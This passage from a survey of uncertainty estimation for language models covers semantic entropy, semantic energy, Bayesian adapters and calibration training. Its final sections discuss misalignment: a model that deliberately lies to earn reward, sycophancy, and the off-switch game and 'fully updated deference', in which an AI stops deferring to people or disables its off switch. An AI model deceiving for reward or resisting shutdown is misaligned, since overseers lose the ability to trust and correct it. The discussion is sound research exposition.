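| 0 (unrelated) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 |
| 1 (same meaning) | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Ordinary semantic entropy can give only the top or bottom value here, depending on the grouping model's verdict.

McCabe, Melamed and colleagues report in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) that kernel language entropy was state of the art at detecting wrong answers when it appeared. They object that the method is harder to interpret and adds settings to choose, such as how to turn entailment judgements into similarities. It also still requires many samples.

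### Errors that never vary

A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets a semantic entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues noted this but did not measure how often it happens. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Semantic Energy* for two newer models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Baidu's ERNIE-21B-A3B. On a set of Chinese factual questions, when all of Qwen3-8B's sampled answers to a question had the same meaning, they were wrong 44% of the time.

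Their alternative uses the raw scores that a model calculates for each token before the softmax. The softmax keeps only the differences between scores. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 15, 12 and 11, although the higher scores may come from a subject on which the model had more training. Semantic energy groups the answers by meaning as before, then adds up the average raw score of each answer in a group:

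energy of a group = −(1/n) Σ (average raw score of the answer's tokens)

Here n is the number of sampled answers, and lower energy means more confidence. The table compares the two measures.

| Model and questions | Unanimous answers that were wrong | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, semantic energy | AUROC, semantic energy on unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
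| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 25% | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE, Chinese | 23% | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE, trivia | 14% | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all the sampled answers to each question agree in meaning, semantic entropy is always zero, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Semantic energy recovers some information, but its AUROC of 0.59 to 0.67 is too low to make consistent errors easy to find. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge a theoretical weakness. Adding the same amount to every raw score (logit) does not change the usual training loss, so that loss does not force the overall level of the logits to reflect knowledge.

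The 44% figure is a serious problem for anyone planning to trust unanimous answers. The lowest semantic entropy means the model is consistent, and the chance that a consistent answer is right varies widely with the model and the subject. Kuhn and colleagues had also warned that the method does not protect against a model capable of deception.

### Lack of knowledge, or many right answers

Ma and colleagues argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) also classifies it as aleatoric, and criticises the original paper for lacking a proper theoretical grounding. This classification is correct under the standard decomposition, because all the samples come from one setting of the weights, so the BALD score is zero.

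Yet Farquhar and colleagues attribute confabulations to a lack of knowledge, which is epistemic uncertainty. The two positions are compatible if a single large network can express ignorance in its own output, as Kirsch's work on image models suggested. Neither semantic entropy paper claims to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. Kuhn and colleagues avoided mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models, and the Nature paper left the separation to future work.

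Mixing the two causes problems when a question has many correct answers. If a question asks for a prime number below 30 and the model gives ten different correct answers, the semantic entropy is log 10, or 2.30 nats. That is the highest score ten samples can produce, and far above the 0.80 for the composer's birthplace. McCabe and colleagues built a dataset of 131 such open questions, one of which has 722 acceptable kinds of answer.

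A question can also be ambiguous. Walha and colleagues give the example of asking who has won the most World Series in baseball, which could refer to a team or a player. Their method generates several clarified versions of the question and samples answers to each. Differences in answers between versions count as aleatoric uncertainty, and variation within each version counts as epistemic. This would not help with the prime number question, which is already clear.

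The grouping model is another source of error. Kuhn and colleagues checked theirs against 300 hand-labelled cases and found it 92.7% accurate on trivia and 95.5% on the reading questions. The Nature paper includes a failure on a question about when a television service was launched. One sampled answer gave only the year and two gave the full date. The grouping model put the year in a separate group from the full dates, which produced an entropy of 0.64 nats even though the answers did not contradict each other. Farquhar and colleagues conceded that grouping requires context and judgement. For the biographies, they used a different entailment model and a looser rule, under which two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted it.

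### Ten samples are too few for an accurate value

If a model could give 20 different answers to a question, ten samples cannot reveal them all. The discrete version assigns the missing meanings a probability of zero, so it tends to underestimate the entropy. McCabe and colleagues measured the shortfall by comparing ten-sample estimates with values from 100 samples. They borrowed a remedy from ecologists, who face the same problem when estimating how many species live in a forest from the few they have seen.

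The correction starts with the number of meanings that appeared exactly once. In the composer example, only Linz did. The estimated "coverage" C is therefore 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, which leaves about a tenth of the probability for answers not yet seen. An estimator by Chao and Shen scales each observed share p by C, and gives extra weight to meanings that a sample of size n could easily have missed:

entropy = −Σ C p log(C p) / [1 − (1 − C p)ⁿ]

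For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the result is 1.00 nats instead of 0.80. McCabe and colleagues refined this by also using the entailment model's probabilities to estimate how many meanings exist. The table gives the average squared error of both versions for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Question set | Discrete semantic entropy | Refined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step factual questions | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Reading questions | 0.78 | 0.50 |
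| Open questions with many answers | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Biomedical questions | 1.68 | 0.80 |

An average squared error of 1.68 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3, which is large for a score that cannot exceed 2.3 with ten samples. The error matters most to someone who needs the value itself, for example to set one threshold for several models. The shortfall is not uniform, because the refined estimate also ranked wrong answers above right ones better than the other versions of semantic entropy did, and an equal underestimate for every answer would not change their ranking.

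The original papers had presented small sample sizes as less of a problem. Kuhn and colleagues described their estimator as unbiased and said that fewer than 20 samples were often enough. The Nature paper noted that the discrete version converges as the number of samples grows.

### Use as a training signal

Developers have also used semantic entropy to decide how much a model should learn from each question. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way of training models to reason, the model writes several answers to a question and each receives a reward. The training signal for an answer is

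advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Some developers reduce the training signal when semantic entropy is high because they consider scattered answers unreliable. In *Why Semantic Entropy Fails*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue that this can suppress the most useful questions. Suppose half of a model's answers are right and the other half share one mistake. The entropy is 0.693 nats, and the model can learn from the difference in rewards which half to imitate. If each half makes a different mistake, the entropy is the same, but all the rewards are equal and the model has nothing to learn from. Semantic entropy also treats a near miss and a wild guess as equally different from the right answer.

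Zhang and colleagues proposed two replacements that measure how far apart the answers are in meaning, and combined them with a measure of how much the rewards vary. They trained small models with 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on questions about stories and on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Training method | Stories | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 66.2 | not reported |
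| With semantic entropy | 71.8 | 68.5 |
| With kernel language entropy | 72.0 | 67.5 |
| With average distance between answers | 72.6 | 74.7 |
| With distance from the consensus | 73.8 | 73.8 |

The paper's title overstates these results. Semantic entropy improved on plain GRPO by more than five points on stories, and the best replacement added two more. On MATH500, Seed-GRPO, a fuller method built around semantic entropy, scored 75.4% and beat both replacements. The simple semantic-entropy version failed most clearly on a set of competition problems from 2024, scoring 15.6%, compared with 16.7% for the model before this training. Kuhn and colleagues designed the measure to detect errors, and its limits as a training signal are weak evidence of how well it does that.

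### Evidence on reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of working before they answer, so it is unclear which part of their output to compare. Two correct solutions to a mathematics problem may take different routes. Zhang and colleagues point out that two solutions can also be nearly identical until a single error makes one wrong.

Ma and colleagues avoided the difficulty by comparing only the final answers. They turned on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode and discarded the working. Semantic energy did better than semantic entropy, as it had with reasoning off. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely semantic entropy tracked a model's success rate on mathematics problems. The correlation was −0.73 on MATH500 but only −0.44 on harder Olympiad problems (−1 would mean that success always fell as entropy rose). Entropy over tokens had correlations of −0.32 and −0.42, so grouping by meaning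 helped a great deal on MATH500 and hardly at all on the Olympiad problems.

These are small models by the standards of late 2026, and neither experiment shows how well semantic entropy works on the strongest reasoning systems. Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and expected it to become more competitive. A later test on their biography data supports this. With Qwen3-32B, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, compared with 0.662 for standard semantic entropy, whereas they had found that semantic entropy scored higher with GPT-4.

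### Rejecting doubtful passages in long answers

That test comes from OATML's most recent work on the subject. In *Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling*, Li, Channing and colleagues (2026) observe that errors in long answers "snowball". Once a model has written that a chemist was a physicist, the following sentences may describe a career in physics. Their method, SHARS, checks the text as the model writes it, so later sentences build only on claims that passed.

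*Building Reliable Long-Form Generation via Hallucination Rejection Sampling* describes a system that checks a model's output one sentence at a time, according to an unofficial summary by PaperNotes. After the model writes a sentence, a detector splits it into claims, turns them into questions and computes the semantic entropy of the sampled answers. The system keeps the sentence if every claim passes and discards it if every claim fails. If only some pass, the model rewrites the sentence using only those claims. After several complete rejections in a row, the system stops writing, so it may give no answer at all.

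The detector also corrects some weaknesses of the biography method. It attaches each claim to a named person or thing to make the questions less ambiguous. It also prompts the model to list every valid answer, which should stop a question with several right answers from being mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge. These changes raised the AUROC on the biography data from 0.662 to 0.729.

The main experiment used Qwen3-32B and FactScore, a benchmark that counts how many claims in a long answer have support in a reference source.

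| Method | Questions answered | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 99.5% | 9.7 | 8.8 | 52.4% |
| Self-Endorse, the best earlier method tested | 91.8% | 8.4 | 4.9 | 63.2% |
| SHARS, set for more information | 92.9% | 11.7 | 4.2 | 73.5% |
| SHARS, set for higher precision | 82.4% | 11.1 | 3.1 | 78.4% |

SHARS's answers contained more supported claims than ordinary ones, so it did not gain accuracy merely by writing less. The version in the last row left 17.6% of questions unanswered, so part of its improvement may come from declining harder ones. When Li and colleagues replaced semantic entropy with entropy over tokens, the share of supported claims was still 70.1%, so most of the gain came from checking each sentence and trying again rather than from semantic entropy itself.

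According to PaperNotes, SHARS needs roughly 10 to 50 times as much computation as ordinary generation, which would rule it out for many chatbots but perhaps not for a medical or legal report. SHARS also doesn't check claims against outside sources. If the model gives the same false answer to every question about a claim, the claim passes, and the next sentence can build on it.

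## Other uncertainty estimates for language models

Semantic entropy draws all its samples from a single set of weights, so it leaves out the distribution over weights that the Oxford programme began with. Some researchers have tried to restore that distribution for a small part of a language model. Others prompt the model for an estimate of its confidence, or train it to give accurate estimates. Sampling, measuring disagreement and abstaining have carried over from image classifiers to language models, but feature density and posteriors over a whole network's weights mostly have not.

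### Obstacles to using the earlier methods

Deep ensembles require the most computing power. In *Position*, a paper arguing that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024) concede that even industry leaders can run short of processors for training one large model. Few organisations could therefore train an ensemble of five.

MC dropout requires a network trained with dropout. Developers often pretrain large language models without it, and switching off random units in such a model would mostly make its answers worse.

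Predictive entropy and the BALD score need a list of possible answers. Multiple-choice questions supply one, but open-ended questions do not.

Feature density has a different problem, which is that few questions look unfamiliar to a language model trained on much of the public web. DDU flags a photograph whose features lie far from those of the training images, but a question about a little-known composer's birthplace uses ordinary words in an ordinary order. Its features may lie close to those of many questions the model can answer, even if the model doesn't know the birthplace. Gillis and Trappenberg rate feature-density methods highly for image classifiers but treat language models as an "emerging adjacent area". Probes on hidden states use a language model's features, but they learn from labels which features predict errors and don't measure distance from the training data.

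### A posterior over small adapters

Developers often adapt a finished language model to a new task with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction, the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + B A

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain only 65,536. The adapters add about 6 million weights to Llama-2-7B, which has 7 billion.

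Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, put a posterior over the adapters alone. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the adapters in the usual way.
2. Measure how sharply the loss curves around the trained weights. A steep curve means the data determine a weight closely, and a flat one means many values would fit.
3. Fit a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with covariance (F + λI)⁻¹, where F is the curvature and λ the strength of the prior.
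4. Work out how much this uncertainty would move the model's raw scores, sample scores accordingly, and average the softmax outputs.

Suppose a model is choosing between two answers, and the raw score of one is 4 higher than the other's. Softmax gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 0.98. If this gap has a standard deviation of 4 under the Gaussian, the averaged probability is 0.82. The model still picks the same answer, but with less confidence.

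A full covariance matrix for 6 million weights would have 36 trillion entries, so Yang and colleagues approximated the curvature one layer at a time. A simpler version that treated every weight as independent did not consistently improve calibration. That fits the earlier finding that mean-field approximations lose uncertainty by ignoring correlations.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on six sets of common-sense questions. The table gives the expected calibration error for three of them.

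| Method | Winogrande (small) | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.312 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| MC dropout on the adapters | 0.294 | 0.124 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 0.247 | 0.099 | 0.133 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 0.228 | 0.116 | 0.158 |
| Laplace, all adapters | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.064 |

Dropout barely helped and the ensemble helped a little. Laplace-LoRA reduced the error by more than half on all three, with about the same accuracy as ordinary fine-tuning. It increased training memory by 1–5% and should increase training time by about 1%.

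Laplace-LoRA's advantage shrank when Yang and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training data to tune each method, which let them include temperature scaling. Laplace-LoRA had a lower calibration error than temperature scaling on five of the six tasks, but often by a small margin. Temperature scaling had the lower error on the sixth, at 0.046 compared with 0.075.

The OpenBookQA model still struggled with unfamiliar subjects, answering only about 37% of law questions correctly. Laplace-LoRA reduced the calibration error on these questions from 0.352 to 0.247, which means the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by about 25 percentage points on average.

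### What the adapters add to simple rescaling

Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, argue that the usual tests of these methods reveal little because the base model already answers most of the questions correctly. On ARC-Challenge, a common benchmark, fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. They added tasks with more left to learn, such as working out the output of a logic circuit, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 38.7% to 84.2%.

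The results also show that fine-tuning can make a model's confidence less reliable. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 50.2% to 51.3% but also raised the average log loss from 1.75 to 4.76. That is like lowering the typical probability given to the right answer from 17% to under 1%.

Samplawski and colleagues tested text models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and vision-language models of 2 to 8 billion. On OpenBookQA, temperature scaling was competitive with two of the best Bayesian adapters at every size. On Winogrande, the Bayesian methods gave better uncertainty estimates when training data were scarce, but the differences between all methods shrank as the training set grew. They concluded that anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

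Samplawski and colleagues compared Bayesian and non-Bayesian adapters at active learning, on a task that required matching a plotted curve to its equation. They started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time. Every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA achieved a lower log loss than the non-Bayesian ones. However, they chose examples using the BALD score for the Bayesian models and predictive entropy for the others. The Bayesian models also averaged several predictions at test time, which can lower log loss by itself. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from choosing better examples.

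Most of these methods need ten passes through the whole language model for each answer, even though only the adapters vary. Laplace-LoRA avoids the repeated passes, but its memory use during inference grew much faster with model size than that of any other method. The small overhead that Yang and colleagues reported for Laplace-LoRA was for training.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that extends to models of 30 billion parameters. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and takes about 1.2 times as long to train as ordinary LoRA. It reduced calibration error by up to 84%. But a posterior over adapters covers only uncertainty about what the model learned in fine-tuning. If the frozen weights contain a false belief, the model may repeat it with every sampled adapter.

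### Keeping disagreement as a range

An ensemble of adapters normally averages its members' predictions. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) object in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* that averaging hides whether the members agree. A disagreement score such as BALD recovers some of that information, but using it still requires choosing a threshold.

Their alternative records the lowest and highest probabilities that the adapters give each answer. The model returns a single answer only if that answer's lowest probability exceeds the highest probability of every rival. Otherwise it returns every answer whose highest probability is not below any rival's lowest.

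| Case | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters roughly agree | 0.55 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.40 | 0.05 | Commit to A |
| Adapters disagree | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.60 | 0.05 | Return A and B |

For open-ended questions, the method first groups complete answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and then applies the rule to the groups.

Manchingal and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73–91% of the time and were right in 89–98% of those cases. Corrupting the supporting text reduced the share of committed answers from 87–92% to 65–71%. On questions with a supporting passage, their method was up to 19 percentage points more accurate than semantic entropy and Laplace-LoRA when all three answered the same share of questions.

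The rule has no explicit threshold, but the choice of adapters has a similar effect. Adding an adapter can widen the ranges but never narrow them, so a larger or more varied ensemble commits less often. The rule detects disagreement between adapters but not doubt that they all share. If every adapter gives three answers probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the model commits to the first, although its reported confidence is only 0.40. A system that hands doubtful cases to a person would need to check the reported confidence too.

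### Asking the model, and training it to answer

A much simpler method is to ask the model whether its answer is right. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, presenting the question as a choice between (a) yes and (b) no. The confidence is

P(a) / [P(a) + P(b)]

If the model gives "(a)" a probability of 0.6 and "(b)" 0.2, its confidence is 0.75. They found that these estimates were better calibrated in more capable models, and suggested that models were best at judging their own answers.

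In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) disputed both points. They tested Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on questions from 57 subjects, removing the multiple-choice options so that the models had to write their own answers. When simply prompted for their confidence, more accurate models were not better calibrated. They were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the best prompted model still did far worse than the weakest model the team had trained to estimate confidence.

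To train a model in this way, they graded its answers as right or wrong and fine-tuned a LoRA adapter to predict the grade. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat the simpler methods and worked almost as well as 20,000. They added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's predictions, which reduced calibration error from 0.299 to 0.108. A probe on frozen features worked less well, particularly on open-ended questions.

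Another method in the comparison sampled ten answers, grouped them by meaning, and used a group's share of the probability as the confidence. It was well calibrated but poor at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Asking the model to write its confidence as a percentage ranked answers better but was less well calibrated.

The trained estimates transferred to subjects that were almost absent from the training data, and gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions. To find out what the adapters had learned, Kapoor and colleagues kept each question and its grade but swapped the model's answer for a wrong one. An adapter trained on this altered data did surprisingly well, but much worse than one trained on the real answers, so the skill comes partly from recognising hard questions and partly from judging the answer itself.

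Mistral 7B predicted Llama-2-7B's errors better than Llama-2-7B predicted its own. This counts against the idea that good confidence estimates require access to a model's own beliefs. It also weakens the case for a posterior over Llama-2-7B's weights, since an outside model can learn to predict Llama-2-7B's mistakes from graded examples.

In a preliminary study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from Mistral 7B. They relied more on answers with high confidence scores when the scores were informative, and mostly ignored random scores. The scores mainly helped the weakest participants and did less for average accuracy. This is a small, direct test of an assumption in Gal's original argument, that people will act sensibly on a warning.

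### How later training changes confidence

Yang and colleagues, citing a 2023 OpenAI report, write that large pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated but fine-tuned ones are typically overconfident, even after large-scale training to follow instructions. One possible reason is that pretraining rewards accurate probabilities for the next word, whereas training on human feedback rewards answers people prefer. Manchingal and colleagues cite evidence that, after such training, a model's verbal confidence is often a better guide than its token probabilities.

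Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now the standard way to train reasoning models, gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured how this training changed the confidence of Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Confidence also varied much less between answers, which makes it less useful for deciding which ones to check.

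A correctness reward gives a model no reason to admit doubt. *RL-ARC* (2026) therefore also uses the Brier score, which is the squared difference between stated confidence c and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model is right with probability p, its expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The expected penalty is lowest when the model's stated confidence equals its probability of being right. A model that is right 70% of the time has an expected penalty of 0.30 if its stated confidence is always 100%, and 0.21 if it is always 70%. *RL-ARC* applies this idea to stated confidence in the reasoning as well as in the answer.

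A suitable reward does not guarantee useful confidence estimates. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even after training for calibration, models' stated confidences cluster on a few values, and right and wrong answers share those values. The paper proposes reading confidence from the model as a continuous number instead of sampled text, so that training can adjust it directly. This method had the best accuracy and calibration of those the paper compared on mathematics and code.

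*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces part of the problem of poor calibration to the start of training. Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values a model produces, so a model that nearly always outputs "95%" rarely learns that "60%" would score better. An extra fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning trains the model to use a wider range of values, with targets derived from its own repeated attempts at each question. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

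The rise in overconfidence was measured in one 8-billion-parameter model, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may behave differently. A 2025 paper by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cites improving calibration among leading models.

### Uncertainty from missing context

In *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025) mainly discuss what a model should do once it is uncertain. They argue that existing work concentrates too much on rejecting uncertain answers. Often the uncertainty comes from an incomplete request, and the model would remove it by asking the user a question or running a search.

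They propose to call uncertainty epistemic if some available experiment can reduce it. An experiment here can be collecting training data, but also retrieving a document or asking for clarification. For a request x, an answer Y and missing context C, the reducible part is

H(Y | x) − average over C of H(Y | x, C)

This is the formula for the BALD score, with the missing context in place of the weights. Suppose a user asks when a train leaves but doesn't name the day. The model gives 8:00 and 9:00 equal probability, so the entropy is 0.693 nats. It gives 8:00 a 90% probability on weekdays and 9:00 a 90% probability at weekends, and it gives equal probability to the user meaning either. Asking about the day would reduce the entropy to 0.325, a gain of 0.368. Asking about luggage wouldn't reduce it, so the system should ask about the day.

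Other researchers have used the same quantity but classified it as aleatoric, because the ambiguity is in the input. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that one such paper contradicts itself by calling this uncertainty aleatoric, and so irreducible by definition, and then recommending that the system reduce it by asking the user. Their definition avoids this by making the label depend on what the system can do, so uncertainty about the train would be irreducible for a chatbot that cannot ask questions.

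The calculation requires probabilities for the possible context, which the paper suggests a language model can simulate. If the model has never learned that the timetable changes on public holidays, the calculation will show no benefit from asking about them. Clarifying questions therefore help only with gaps the model can anticipate.

### Do large models need Bayesian deep learning?

Papamarkou and colleagues make the broadest case for keeping weight posteriors. They open with a chemistry question on which two chatbots mistook sulfuric acid's formula for osmium tetroxide's. Bing Chat gave its confidence as 100% and Llama-2-70B as 90%. They argue that Bayesian methods could reduce such overconfidence, make better use of small datasets, help choose what to label, and let models update as new data arrive.

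The example is stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedy. Kapoor, Andrew Gordon Wilson (also a co-author of *Position*) and colleagues reduced overconfidence by training on graded answers, without estimating a posterior.

*Position* calls Bayesian work on language models relatively unexplored and says the field needs more convincing applications. It leaves open whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles. It also accepts that if estimating uncertainty takes much more computation than ordinary prediction, developers might do better to use the extra computation to improve accuracy.

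Some of the strongest criticism came from within the field, at a seminar in Germany in November 2024 that Ghahramani helped to organise. *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, by Fortuin, Khan and colleagues, reports the discussions. Laurence Aitchison, a co-author of both *Position* and Laplace-LoRA, argued that pretraining does not need Bayesian methods. If a model sees each training example only once, it is tested on each example before learning from it, so overfitting is not a concern. He also argued that the usual training objective is then equivalent to Bayesian model averaging. The argument weakens when developers reuse data, and he saw a clearer role for Bayesian methods in fine-tuning. Even where the argument holds, it concerns the quality of predictions and does not provide a separate measure of epistemic uncertainty.

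Participants also debated the motion that "Bayes is useless if we cannot scale to LLMs". Supporters said that the field would lose relevance if its methods did not work on the models people use. Opponents replied that Bayesian methods remain valuable for scientific experiments, clinical trials and other problems with little data, and that a language model could serve as the prior. Yingzhen Li of Imperial College London expected Bayesian methods to need less extra computation as researchers designed them around modern hardware.

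The participants agreed that uncertainty estimates were a key benefit of Bayesian methods, but admitted that other methods can sometimes provide them. They thought the ability to update a model on new data without fully retraining it was harder to replace. Gal's thesis, by contrast, promoted Bayesian networks mainly for their uncertainty estimates.

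## Whether uncertainty estimates address misalignment

A misaligned system competently pursues something other than what its designers or users intend. Gal's sense of AI safety concerns mistaken predictions that endanger people, and he called it "rather different" from others in the field. He did not claim in his thesis to prevent misalignment.

He cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) by Amodei and colleagues as a contrast, but that paper lists both kinds of problem. Two of its five problems, reward hacking and harmful side effects, come from giving a system the wrong objective. Another, robustness to distributional shift, covers unfamiliar inputs such as the cat on the dog-breed website.

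Whether uncertainty estimates can help with a wrong objective depends on what the uncertainty is about.

| Uncertainty about | Who is uncertain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The model | Is this animal a spaniel? |
| The intended goal | The model | Do users want the true breed or a flattering one? |
| The model's motives | A human overseer | Did the model say "spaniel" because it believed it? |

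Nearly all the methods described so far estimate uncertainty about facts. BAL-PM is a partial exception because it chooses which human preferences to collect, and those preferences are evidence about the goal.

### Accurate beliefs and a wrong aim

An agent's choice of action depends on the probabilities it gives to outcomes and on its utilities, or how much it values each outcome. Better uncertainty estimates improve the probabilities, but misalignment is a fault in the utilities. Suppose the dog-breed website sells pedigree certificates, and its developers reward the model for sales. The model gives a 99% probability that a dog is a mongrel. Answering "spaniel" sells a certificate 30% of the time, compared with 1% for "mongrel", so the model answers "spaniel". Its probabilities for the breed may be perfectly calibrated and its BALD score close to zero. An alarm based on epistemic uncertainty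 would not go off, and more accurate probabilities would only help the model choose the false answer that sells the most certificates.

Semantic entropy would not catch this lie either, because it is zero if the model always answers "spaniel". The Nature paper also excluded falsehoods that a model produces in pursuit of a reward.

However, a wrong aim can also result from ambiguous training data. Suppose a warehouse robot learns to fetch parcels, and every parcel ordered during training is red. "Fetch the ordered parcel" and "fetch the red parcel" fit the data equally well. Several robots trained from different random starts might split between these aims, and their disagreement over the first order for a blue parcel would then be a useful warning. But colour may be easier to learn than order numbers, in which case the robots would all learn to fetch red parcels and would agree with each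 other.

### Calibration and general capability

A related criticism is that some safety research measures only how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this by correlating safety benchmark scores with general capability across dozens of models. If a safety score rises whenever developers build a larger model, a company can present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety.

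For calibration, the answer depended on the measure. The table gives the correlation with accuracy.

| Measure | Language models | Image models |
|---|---|---|
| Root-mean-square calibration error | 20.1% | 15.2% |
| Brier score | 95.5% | 98.5% |

The Brier score, where lower is better, combines calibration with accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time but always states 100% confidence is overconfident, yet it scores 0.10. Ren and colleagues therefore recommended calibration error for comparing models. By that measure, chat models were on average 11.5% worse than base models, which have had no training to follow instructions.

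These results support part of the Oxford argument, because they suggest that making models more capable will not be enough to make them calibrated. They do not connect calibration with good aims. In the same study, more capable chat models were more sycophantic, meaning they more often repeated the user's preferred answer (a correlation of −66.8% between capability and the safety score). Ren and colleagues did not test whether better-calibrated models were less sycophantic.

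### The off-switch game

The argument that uncertainty can address misalignment begins with uncertainty about the goal. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues at Berkeley analysed a robot that tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that person wants. The robot can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

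Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a person who knows their own preferences will allow the action only when it is good, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Gain from deferring |
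|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse for a robot than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the person's choice gives it useful information. But the incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If the robot assigns a probability of 0.99 to the action being good, acting at once is better whenever the penalty for asking, such as from a short delay, exceeds 0.1.

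Human error weakens the incentive further. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, and the robot's probability that the action is good is p (at least one half), the values are

acting = 10(2p − 1)

deferring = 10p − 10e

Deferring is better only when the person's error rate, e, is less than 1 − p, the probability the robot assigns to being wrong itself. At p = 0.6 the robot defers to anyone who is wrong less than 40% of the time, and at p = 0.99 only to someone who is wrong less than 1% of the time. Refusing to defer is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch.

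*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reached a compatible result in a version where the robot learns preferences from the person's signals. If the person is only partly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty may not be enough, however, because a robot at p = 0.99 is still uncertain but will not defer to someone who is wrong 5% of the time.

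Designers cannot solve this by making the robot permanently unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true Bayesian posterior. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The off-switch argument is most closely linked to Bayesian deep learning here, because the robot needs an accurate posterior over human preferences. If its approximation is ten times too confident, as mean-field inference often was between clusters of data, the robot could act when it should ask.

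### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the off-switch model is limited because it treats the person's decision as the robot's only source of information about the goal. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, learn what it needs from them and then decide for itself.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) developed a similar point into an objection called "fully updated deference". An uncertain agent defers to people because they know something about its goal that it does not, but it can learn much of this by watching them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer, even if its conclusions are wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour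 and is uncertain only about the colour.

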